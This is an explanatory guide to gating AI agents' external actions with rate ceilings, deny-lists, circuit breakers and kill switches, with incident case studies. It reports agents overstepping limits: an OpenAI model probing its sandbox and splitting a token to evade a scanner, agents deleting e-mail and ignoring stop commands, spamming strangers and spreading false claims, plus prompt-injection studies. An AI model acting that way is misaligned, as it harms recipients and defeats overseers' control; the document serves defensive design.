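# Rate ceilings, deny-lists, circuit breakers and kill switches for AI systems that send and post

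## What the four controls do

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and supplies with tools for taking actions. Agents now take external actions, which are actions that have effects outside the AI system, such as answering customers' e-mail, posting in public, opening support tickets and making payments. Many external actions are hard or impossible to undo, and software performs them faster than any person can check them. Four controls limit the damage without relying on the model's judgement. A rate ceiling is a hard limit on the number of actions, or their total value, in a given time. A deny-list names the recipients, destinations or types of action that the system always refuses. A circuit breaker blocks further actions automatically when a measured signal crosses a threshold. A kill switch lets a person or a monitoring program stop an agent, or a whole class of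 its actions, on command.

### How a message gets out

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that passes its requests on for execution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the word "harness" has spread without a single definition. Some authors use it only for the software that runs the agent, and use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that developers assemble beforehand. The wider sense, which includes both, is more useful here because it fits the division of labour described in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), where the model proposes steps and the harness determines what it can do.

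Suppose an agent answers a customer's letter. The harness combines the operator's instructions, the letter and a record of earlier steps into one long text and gives it to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a tool ("send e-mail") and fills in the recipient, subject and body. Nothing has happened outside the system yet. The harness reads the request and runs the tool, which contacts an outside service such as a mail provider, and the provider delivers the message. The harness then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) also has a phase in which the harness checks whether the text has grown too long and needs condensing.

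The gate is the point between the tool call and the outside service where software separate from the model examines an action and then admits, holds or refuses it. Dehghantanha (2026) argues in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, that the model is an untrusted source of commands, so other code must validate its output before anything executes. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) builds such a gate as a separate program that every side effect must pass through before it reaches the outside world.

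Khan also defines the commit point as the moment after which the sender alone can no longer revoke an action. For an e-mail, it is the handover for delivery, and for a payment, it is the request that captures the money. Drafting letters, even a thousand of them, does not pass the commit point. The gate has to come before this point, while a refusal still leaves the recipient unaffected, because afterwards the company can only apologise or ask for its money back.

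### One fault, four responses

For example, a company's agent might answer customer mail, sending 600 messages on a normal day and 120 in its busiest hour, or two a minute. It runs as four workers, which are copies of the program that take mail from the same queue. The sending rate depends entirely on how much customers write, because the software doesn't limit it. If nothing limited them, the four workers could together send 300 messages a minute and reach a normal day's total in two minutes.

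Suppose a faulty database update marks every closed case in the archive as open, and the agent begins writing to thousands of former customers to apologise for the delay. The letters are polite and correctly addressed, but unwanted. Suppose also that one address in five no longer works and that an error report for a dead address comes back after one minute. If no control is in place and an employee notices the problem after twenty minutes, the agent will have sent 6,000 letters.

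A rate ceiling takes effect when a count reaches a set limit. If the company has fixed the ceiling at 200 messages an hour, the agent reaches it within 40 seconds and the gate refuses the rest until the next hour begins, when another 200 can leave. A token bucket, a common way to build a ceiling, would release the new allowance gradually. The ceiling doesn't check whether a message is wanted, so on an unusually busy day it would also refuse the 201st legitimate reply in an hour. The gate in *Causality Laundering* (2026) has a simple rule of this kind, refusing calls to any tool that the agent has called more than 100 times in a session.

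A deny-list blocks only what matches an entry on it. The list might hold the addresses of people who have asked the company never to write again, and the gate blocks any letter to them from the first attempt, however fast or slowly the agent works. Everyone else in the archive still gets an apology, so if one former customer in fifty is on the list, 5,880 of the 6,000 letters go out. Deny-lists can also cover things other than addresses. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that operates a computer, rejects any plan containing one of about thirty forbidden patterns, such as commands that erase files. It also has an allow-list of eleven permitted tools and refuses anything not on it.

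A circuit breaker trips, meaning it switches from allowing actions to blocking them, in response to a measured signal, here the error reports from dead addresses. In this example, it trips at the twentieth report within ten minutes. The agent sends its hundredth letter after 20 seconds, and the twentieth report arrives a minute later. By then about 400 letters have gone out, and the breaker blocks the rest. Some overshoot is normal because the signal has to exist before anything can measure it. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes a spending breaker that ends an agent's run when the cumulative cost passes a preset limit of between 5 and 50 cents. The paper states explicitly that this breaker stops later calls but does nothing about the cost of the call that tripped it.

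A circuit breaker may also work by counting, so it is easy to confuse with a rate ceiling. A ceiling refuses only the excess and keeps admitting actions up to its limit every hour, whereas a tripped breaker refuses everything until a person or a recovery rule resets it. The company benefits from having both, because the ceiling limits the first burst to 200 letters and the breaker, which trips 80 seconds after the fault begins, blocks the next hour's 200.

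A person has to trigger the kill switch. In this case that makes it the slowest of the four controls, because an employee must first learn of the trouble, and by then 6,000 letters have gone out. Its advantage is that it can stop a fault nobody foresaw. A TechTarget guide by Stephen J. Bigelow describes kill switches that revoke an agent's keys and passwords, cut it off from the network or suspend a single queue. The guide also counts circuit breakers as a type of kill switch, a loose usage that is common in the trade. The terms are clearer when defined by what triggers each control, because a company that has bought a "kill switch" needs to know whether someone must be on hand to use it.

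All four controls can fail to stop a single bad message. If the agent promises one customer a refund that the company does not offer, the message adds only one to the count under the rate ceiling, the customer's address is not on the deny-list, no error trips the circuit breaker, and no employee has a reason to use the kill switch.

### Where the controls come from

The ideas are older than AI agents. Thomas Edison described an early circuit breaker in an 1879 patent application. The device cuts the current when it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry and, unlike a fuse, can be used again afterwards. Michael Nygard brought the name into software in his book *Release It!*, which Semicolony's *Circuit breaker* dates to 2007. In the version that Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker* (2014) describes, a program wraps its calls to a remote service in an object that counts failures. When the count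 reaches a threshold, five in Fowler's sample code, the breaker trips and further calls return an error without reaching the service. Fowler adds that operations staff should be able to trip or reset the breaker by hand. The forerunner of the kill switch is the red emergency-stop button beside a factory machine, and limits on automated trading are a precedent for capping and halting actions that a computer takes at speed. Nygard's pattern needs changing for agents, because it protects a program from a failing service, and an agent's breaker has to protect everyone else from the program. Fowler's basic version also resets the failure count to zero after each successful call, so if an agent sent an unwanted apology and the mail provider accepted it for delivery, the breaker would count that as a success.

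Two of these terms also have other meanings. Some researchers use "circuit breakers" for a way of training a model to break off harmful output, which changes the model itself rather than adding a check on its actions. "Kill switch" also appears in proposals to shut down AI systems across a country or worldwide, which would be up to governments rather than the operator of one agent.

### Why the controls sit outside the model

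An easier alternative is to write the rules into the agent's instructions, such as "send no more than 200 messages an hour", "never write to these people" and "stop when told". Models often comply, but an instruction can drop out of the model's input, or the model can follow other text in the input instead.

An instruction can be lost through compaction. When a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can take in, the harness has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest which e-mails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when prompted to continue but not given permission to delete, it deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the instruction. The experiment imitates a real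 case in which an OpenClaw agent deleted its owner's e-mails. She said compaction "lost my original instruction" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*).

Prohibitions, including every entry in a deny-list written into a prompt, seem especially likely to be lost in compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) traced 269 constraints through 44 real sessions and found that compaction lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch.

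Better memory only partly solves this problem, because a model can retain a rule and still break it. A tool that Wang and colleagues built to store constraints separately from the summary kept over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary methods. Even with the tool, the models' answers violated the constraint in roughly 4% to 7% of test questions. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

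Munirathinam (2026) measured the second problem directly in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* Six models worked on a task until a tool result told them to halt, and they stopped in 28 of 120 trials. When code in the harness scanned for the same message and ended the loop, the run stopped in all 120 trials. As Munirathinam acknowledges, that result was guaranteed by the code's design, so it shows only that the code worked. Without the code, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped every time, while each of the other five models stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials. TechTarget's claim that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it is therefore too strong. Several of the models are also old by now, but an operator who changes models would have to measure again each time. In an earlier experiment, agents using two OpenAI models received the halt as a message in the conversation, acknowledged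 it in all 20 trials and finished the task anyway.

The same study tested a prompt instruction to slow down, similar to a rate ceiling, and found no measurable effect. This evidence is weaker because the task was so short that there was little activity to slow down.

Hostile text can also override an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, which for a customer-mail agent can be any incoming letter. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness and advises designers to constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards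 that contain no language model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Gray Swan AI, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate gives little protection against an attacker who can send a few hundred letters for free.

A model can also recognise an attack and still act on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that some models carried out a tool call in the same response in which they described the claim behind it as forged. This happened in 25 of 509 executions. Other models held back once they detected the forgery, but no prompt-level defence worked across all the models tested.

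There is comparatively little research on what happens at the gate. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 security papers from 2023 to 2025. It classed 66% of them under attacks on the model's inputs and only 4.7%, about four papers, under weaknesses in how agents act.

Moving the decision out of the model can block legitimate actions as well as harmful ones, as a small demonstration in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) shows. A model with access to a payment tool obeyed planted instructions and twice tried to transfer money to an attacker. The outside gate refused both transfers, since its decision did not depend on the model's reasoning. It also refused a legitimate $50 transfer to the user's savings account, because its rule was based only on the type of action, not the recipient or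 amount.

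## Deciding which failures to guard against and how much may go out before a stop

A gate that refuses every payment protects the company but makes the agent useless. Before building any controls, an operator therefore has to decide which failures they should catch and how many unwanted actions the company can tolerate while someone stops the agent. A faster stop helps with failures that build up over many actions, because they leave time to react, but not with failures that do all their damage in one message.

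### Six kinds of failure

The customer-mail agent that wrote to a whole archive of closed cases is an example of runaway repetition, where each message does little harm alone and the damage comes from the number sent. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a real case. The software engineer Chris Boyd says that after he gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts as well. He does not say what caused the messages or how long they went on. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. A ceiling of 20 messages an hour would have spread 500 messages over 25 hours, which would give most people enough time to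 turn the agent off.

An agent can also send a harmless message to the wrong recipient. A blogger at Boxmining moved his OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp to Discord, but the agent kept trying to restore the WhatsApp connection while he slept. Every message from his girlfriend triggered an automatic pairing request to her. Those requests were merely odd, but a customer-mail agent with a similar fault might send one customer's account details to another, and a single message would do the harm.

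Strangers who never asked to hear from an agent are wrong recipients too. AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers and e-mail accounts and lets them pursue open-ended goals. In December 2025 its organisers told ten agents to perform as many random acts of kindness as they could. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you e-mails to programmers and teachers, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a model-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how one of these e-mails was sent. An agent found the address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change, then spent about six minutes filling in and sending the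 message. Pike responded furiously in public, and two other recipients told the agents to stop.

The agent that wrote to Pike sent its first three e-mails that day at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, slowly enough to pass a ceiling of two messages a minute or even ten an hour. An allow-list of people who had written to the agents first would have blocked every one. The organisers later adopted that rule, but as an instruction to the agents rather than a check at a gate. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the organisers had to forbid that too.

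Sometimes the agent acts entirely outside its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to open a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then opened pull request #287.

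OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. A rate ceiling would not have helped, because the model made only one public post, after an hour's work. A rule against outside access was already in place, but it failed because the model could bypass the point where OpenAI enforced it.

An attacker can use hostile text to steer an agent into any of these failures. Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer, quoted in The Star, says the danger is greatest when an agent can read private data, communicate with the outside and take in untrusted content. A customer-mail agent needs all three to do its job. An attack differs from an accident because the attacker can adapt to the controls. A patient attacker can stay just below the rate ceiling that a broken database update would keep hitting, and can pick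 a recipient who is not on any deny-list.

Agents that work together can also spread false beliefs and multiply each other's messages. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that e-mailed charities to promote a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, declined twice, but an agent told the others that Heifer had "validated" the tool. This spread through tens of e-mails and grew into a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports a similar case within the group, where one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and the others spent more than eight hours on it. Messages can multiply because two agents that answer each other's e-mail will keep replying until something outside them intervenes.

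Finally, a single act can do so much harm that the number of acts hardly matters. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts. Willison recounts that after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, the agent published a blog post accusing him by name of prejudice. It is unclear how much a person was directing the agent, but either way the harm to Shambaugh came from one post.

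### Which control bounds which failure

In the table below, "yes" means that the control limits how many unwanted actions get out, though it may not prevent the first one.

| Failure | Rate ceiling | Deny-list | Circuit breaker | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway repetition | Yes | Only for listed recipients | Yes, if the repetition produces a signal | Yes, once someone notices |
| Wrong recipient | Only repeats | Yes, if the list names the recipient | Only repeats that cause errors or complaints | Only repeats |
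| Action beyond the task | Only repeats | Yes, if the list names the action or destination | Only repeats that produce a signal | Only repeats |
| Agent steered by hostile text | Yes for each hour, but the total grows until someone notices | Only for listed destinations | Yes, if the attack changes a measured signal | Yes, once someone notices |
| Agents setting each other off | Yes, if they share one ceiling | Yes, if it bars them from writing to each other | Yes, if it measures their combined traffic | Yes, if it stops them all |
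| Single grave act | No | Only if the list names it | No | No |

None of the four controls stops the failure in the last row, a single grave act that nobody foresaw, like the mistaken promise of a refund. Any rate ceiling above zero lets one disastrous message through.

Several of the cells marked "yes" also depend on details. Before the thank-you e-mails, the AI Village agents had tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. A circuit breaker that measured the share of messages that failed would have tripped on the first day. A breaker that waits for twenty error reports within ten minutes, like the one in the customer-mail example, would probably never have tripped, because 300 messages over ten working days is only 30 a day.

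Deny-lists have a different weakness, which is that a model can reach a result nobody would have approved through steps that each pass a check. In another of OpenAI's incidents, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, which makes it a circuit breaker triggered by a judgement about behaviour. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, but OpenAI tested its own safeguards on the kind of incident that had prompted them.

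### When the stop comes late

When a failure continues over time, the damage depends on the stop time, which is the time from the first unwanted action until no more can pass. It includes the time needed to detect the failure, decide to stop the agent, and propagate the stop to every running copy. People tend to think only of detection, but two cases show how much time the other steps can take.

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, is the owner whose OpenClaw agent lost her instruction in compaction. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, and then deleted more than 200 messages from her main one, according to TechBriefly (2026). She noticed very quickly. Willison (2026) reproduces her screenshots, in which the agent runs one deletion command after another while she asks what it is doing. Entrepreneur's *Why Executives Are Suddenly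 Very Nervous About Autonomous AI*, an opinion piece that draws on Business Insider, adds that she typed "Stop Openclaw" and "Do not do that". Neither message stopped the agent. Compaction explains why it started deleting her e-mail, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to her computer and end the program there.

All these accounts go back to Yue's own posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete e-mails, but the sequence is clear enough. Her stop commands were only more text in the conversation, and she had no kill switch within reach, so the time it took to stop the agent included her run to the computer. One of the agent's commands in her screenshots aimed to bin everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. A rate ceiling that counted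 commands would have counted that as one action, however many e-mails it removed.

The failure at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012 is the best-documented case of a late stop. Knight's software contained no language model, but it sent orders automatically, much faster than anyone could check them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, detailed the events in its findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying them.

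Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight introduced new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When trading opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached that server and activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after it had filled the customers' orders.

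Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the exchanges. They produced more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of short positions (shares it had sold without owning). Getting out of these positions cost it $460 million, or about $10.2 million for each minute the router ran.

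Knight had warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming the error, all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account on their monitoring screen. That account had a limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute that morning, so the account would have passed its limit within a second.

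Nothing happened when it did, because Knight had not linked the limit or the monitoring screen to the software that sent orders. The screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Only a person could act on what it showed, and Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In the process, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

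Knight had the technical means to build the missing link. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. The SEC, which found that Knight had breached its Market Access Rule, also pointed out that the router lacked a simpler check, which would have compared the orders leaving it with the orders that had entered. Either control at the router's exit would have stopped the trading within seconds instead of three quarters of an hour, though some orders already at the exchanges would still have gone through.

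### The bound on unwanted actions

A ceiling and a stop time together fix the largest number of unwanted actions that can get out:

N = B + r × T

N is that largest number. B is the burst allowance, the number of actions the system may take at once after a quiet period. The ceiling r is the number it may take per minute after that, and T is the stop time in minutes.

The formula follows from how a token bucket works. The bucket holds at most B permits. The gate adds r permits a minute until the bucket is full, and removes one for each message it lets through. When a fault begins, the bucket contains at most B permits, and the gate adds at most r × T more during the next T minutes. Each message needs a permit, so at most B + r × T messages leave before the stop. The real number is often lower, because the bucket may be partly empty when the fault begins and legitimate messages use permits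 too.

In the customer-mail example, suppose an employee notices the unwanted apologies after 20 minutes, needs ten more to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent, and the stop command takes one minute to reach all four workers, for a total stop time of 31 minutes. Without a ceiling, the workers can send 300 messages a minute, or 9,300 in all. With a burst allowance of 20 and a ceiling of two a minute, which equals the agent's normal rate in its busiest hour, they can send at most 20 + 2 × 31 = 82. The ceiling keeps more than 99% of the unwanted messages from going out, even though stopping the agent takes just as long.

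This result holds only if every message passes through the gate and all the workers draw on the same bucket. If each of the four workers has its own bucket, the bound rises to 328. The gate also has to count in a unit that reflects the possible harm. One message to a mailing list with 500 members uses one permit but reaches 500 people, much as one command could empty most of Yue's inbox. For payments, the sensible unit is money. With a burst allowance of $500, a ceiling of $50 a minute and the same stop time, an agent can pay out at most $2,050 before it stops.

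### Working back from a tolerable number

An operator can also use the formula in the other direction by choosing N first, for example by estimating how much damage the staff could put right afterwards. If the company has two employees who could each telephone 25 people in a day to explain an unwanted letter, it might accept an N of 50. The present settings would then be too loose, because they allow 82 with a stop time of 31 minutes.

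One remedy is to lower the ceiling. The formula rearranges to r = (N − B) / T, which here is 30 / 31, or just under one message a minute. That is about 58 an hour, but customers need up to 120 replies in the busiest hour. The company would then delay about half of its genuine replies to guard against a fault that may never occur.

The alternative is to keep the ceiling at two a minute and shorten the stop time to the 15 minutes given by T = (N − B) / r. The employee needs 20 minutes just to notice the problem, so a faster decision cannot be enough, and the company needs automatic detection. The circuit breaker from the earlier example would not trip. Under the new ceiling, no more than 40 letters can leave in any ten minutes, and with one address in five dead, they produce only about eight of the twenty error reports required to trip it.

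The company therefore has to set the breaker's threshold with the ceiling in mind. If five error reports trip the breaker, the fifth dead address comes up at around the 25th letter, sent two and a half minutes after the fault begins. The error report arrives a minute later, so sending stops after three and a half minutes. At most 27 letters get out, well within the tolerable 50. The lower threshold is practical only if normal mail rarely goes to dead addresses, which is likely for an agent that answers people who have just written to it.

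If the tolerable number N is smaller than the burst allowance B, no stop time is short enough, and the operator has to reduce B first. N also has to reflect how recipients view the messages. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, told Willison that the thank-you e-mails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time, but that people had reacted more negatively than his team had predicted. The team had already seen its agents e-mail charities in an earlier project, and he conceded that it should probably have changed their instructions then. A company can apologise to a customer who gets one message too many, but a stranger who never wanted contact may object to the first, so it makes sense to set a much lower N for strangers than for existing customers.

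For some actions, such as making a public accusation or releasing confidential results, the tolerable number is zero. The formula has no solution for these, because an agent that can send at all needs a burst allowance of at least one. The operator can remove the tool or have the gate hold each such action until a person approves it. Approval takes staff time, and nobody will read 600 routine replies a day with care, so the company has to reserve it for the few kinds of action where a single mistake would be unacceptable.

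## Placing the controls so that every outgoing action meets them

The limit of 82 unwanted letters holds only if the agent has no second route to the mail provider. An operator therefore has to decide where to put the gate before relying on the limits set in it.

### Complete mediation

Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation. For an agent, it means that no external action takes effect without passing the gate. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to AI agents, pointing out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. The paper defines the agent as the model, the code that drives it and any process that either of them starts. By that definition, mediation is incomplete if the gate checks the model's tool calls but not a script the model has written and launched.

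A single path around the gate is enough to defeat it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a system that requires a valid permit for each protected action. One of its tests opens a direct path to the same effect, and the action goes through even though every permit check on the normal path still works. The gate's log would not show the action, because it never reached the gate.

Even the people who build the gates can easily be wrong when they claim complete mediation. *Governed MCP* (2026) puts its gate in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to reach files and the network. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system passed the gate, but withdrew the claim after a later count found 59 paths, of which 43 passed it. Ten of the other 16 needed no check because they changed nothing, but six could reach protected resources.

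### Five places for a gate

| Position | What the gate can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | The tool's name, its arguments and the session so far | Actions by programs the agent has started, and any other action that isn't a tool call |
| Gateway between harness and tools | The full content of each request sent through it | Tools that the harness runs locally, and direct network connections |
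| Network boundary | The destination of each connection, but often not its content | Unwanted messages to a permitted destination |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and addresses contacted | The meaning of an action, and any operation its sensors don't cover |
| Receiving service | The complete request and the account it came from | Actions on other services, and the reason for the request |

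A gate close to the model has more information about each action, but a gate further out can intercept more routes. Code inside the harness can identify a letter as the reply to a particular customer's complaint. The operating system can detect only that a program has opened a connection to the mail provider. One connection can carry many letters, so a ceiling on connections would be a poor way to limit the number of letters sent.

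*AgentBouncer* (2026) tries to combine both advantages. It intercepts system calls (programs' requests to the kernel) before the kernel carries them out. If a preset profile doesn't cover a request, a language model uses the agent's task to judge whether the request is necessary and safe. This gives the gate more context but makes the decision depend on a model's judgement again. The system reuses each decision for the rest of the run and can extend an approval to everything inside a folder, so one mistaken approval may let through many actions.

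The receiving service can refuse a request whichever route it took. Podala Narasimha (2026) uses this in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The agents have no network route to the server that controls the cluster. They send requests through a gateway to tool servers, which hold the keys and passwords that authorise changes. The gateway checks the arguments as well as the tool's name, because a command that sets the number of running copies of a program is routine if the number is three but shuts the program down if it is zero. The control server then applies some of the same rules again, so it would still refuse a change they forbid if someone used a stolen key to bypass the gateway.

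The second check guards against a mistake in the first, but the operator must now keep two sets of rules consistent. Podala Narasimha also acknowledges that data can still leave through the connection to the model provider, which has to stay open. The paper reports no measurements, so it is not known how well the layers work together in practice.

Most operators can't add rules to the services their agents write to. A company can't control its customers' mail servers, for instance, but it can restrict its own account with the mail provider.

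### Keeping the credentials from the agent

A rule inside the harness covers only the requests that pass through it. If the agent's process holds the key to the mail account, any program the agent starts may be able to read the key and contact the provider directly. OpenAI's long-running model could get its authentication token past the scanner only because it held the token.

Keeping the credentials separate from the agent gives more protection than any rule in the harness. Without the key, an agent that finds an unguarded route might still connect to the mail provider, but the provider would reject its request, which makes the route much less dangerous. It is also easier for the operator to find every copy of a key than to predict everything a capable model might try.

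Controlling the agent's credentials doesn't help with actions that need none, such as posting on a website that accepts anonymous comments. For those, the operator needs a network boundary that blocks all destinations except the few the agent requires.

Separation has to be deliberate, because ordinary automation often lacks it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that on GitHub Actions, the company's service for running automated jobs, all parts of a job normally share one trusted environment. Keys are stored in settings and files that every process on the machine can read. Hostile text could trick an agent that can run commands into finding and publishing those keys.

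### How GitHub separates proposing from publishing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents on GitHub Actions, applies this separation to public posts. For example, a project might want an agent to read each new bug report and create at most three issues, which are entries in the project's public list of bugs and tasks.

The agent runs in a closed container with a key that gives it read-only access to the project. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a firewall limits the container to an allow-list of internet domains. A separate program holds the key to the model provider and forwards the agent's requests, so the agent can use the model without having the key.

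When the agent calls the tool for creating an issue, a server checks that the request has the right form, adds it as a line to a file and reports success, but creates nothing on the site. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that this reply confirms only that the server has recorded the request.

After the agent finishes, a second job checks the file for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. This job uses a second AI agent, which has no write permission, and the workflow ends if the second agent finds a threat. By default, both agents run on the same AI engine, so they may share weaknesses.

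A third job holds the key that gives write access to the project. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the job's steps. The job rechecks the form of each request, counts the requests against the limit, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved domains, checks the destination and resolves references between requests. Publication, the commit point, comes last. If the agent proposes four issues and the limit is three, the job refuses all four. The default limit is one issue and one comment per run.

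Storing the proposals first also gives the gate more time. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a gate that can hold actions, notes that a gate limited to admitting or refusing must decide as soon as a request arrives, often with too little information. A held action can wait for more evidence. Holding an action doesn't work when the agent needs the result to continue, as when it fetches a web page. The gate also has to report a refusal to the agent, or the agent may carry on as if the action had succeeded. GitHub's agent has already finished when the third job makes its decision, so it can't correct a refused post in the same run.

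GitHub accepts that the separation requires one extra job. According to the specification, an agent can still write something plausible but inappropriate within its limits.

The separation is weaker in some places. When the agent proposes changes to code, the specification describes a server that holds a GitHub key while working in a folder the agent can write to, and it lists several further precautions for that case. In the Slack example in GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs*, a guide to connecting other services, the agent supplies only the text and a separate job holds the secret needed to post it. The guide's example for Notion, a note-taking service, is weaker because the server the agent uses for reading holds the same key as the job that writes. Only an allow-list of four reading tools prevents the agent from writing through that server. A read-only key would be safer if the service offers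 one.

### What the guardscope study measured

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, examined how many of an agent's actions different gates check. They listed 15 action paths, which are routes from a model's decision to its effect, and eight designs based on systems in use. They worked out which paths each design should check. The counts below leave out paths where the answer depends on how an operator sets up the system.

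| Design | Paths checked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway for tools reached over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1, and 1 more blocked |
| Gateway that also carries calls to local tools, with direct connections blocked | 3, and 1 more blocked |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 |
| The harness's checks plus an HTTP gateway | 5 |
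| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 |
| Control in the kernel | 13 |

Five of the paths bypass every design below the kernel, so an operator can't cover them by adding an HTTP gateway to the harness's checks. The gateway gives the operator more information about some actions, but the number of checked paths stays at five. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use the designs with narrower coverage.

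The researchers then tested the designs on real software, including the OpenClaw and Pi harnesses and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. They replayed the same 15 actions each time without a language model, so differences in a model's behaviour couldn't affect the result. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and they compared its record with the control's own log. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that missed everything. The same check is useful in launch tests.

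The harness's checks and a gateway together evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, the kernel control tested in the study, checked seven of those eight actions but missed all seven tool calls. The 13 paths are therefore an upper limit for a control in the kernel, and a real product may cover far fewer. The harness's checks and ActPlane together would presumably have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the study didn't test that combination.

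The 15 replayed actions covered only four of the 15 paths. The results for the other 11 come from analysis, and the list of paths may be incomplete. The researchers drew it up in discussion with two AI models, starting from the ones they found in real harnesses.

An action also counts as "checked" whenever it reaches the control, even if the control makes the wrong decision. A gate that approved all 9,300 unwanted apologies would score perfectly. The study also counts every path equally, regardless of which credentials the agent holds. An unchecked path is a serious problem if the agent can send company mail through it, but a much smaller one if the mail provider would reject the request.

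### A placement for the customer-mail agent

For the customer-mail agent, the most important gate belongs in a separate sending service. The four workers can read incoming letters and case records, but only the sending service has the key to the mail account. When the model issues a request to send a letter, the harness puts the text and the case number in a queue. The sending service, which runs under its own account on another machine, takes letters from the queue, applies the four controls and forwards the letters that pass to the mail provider.

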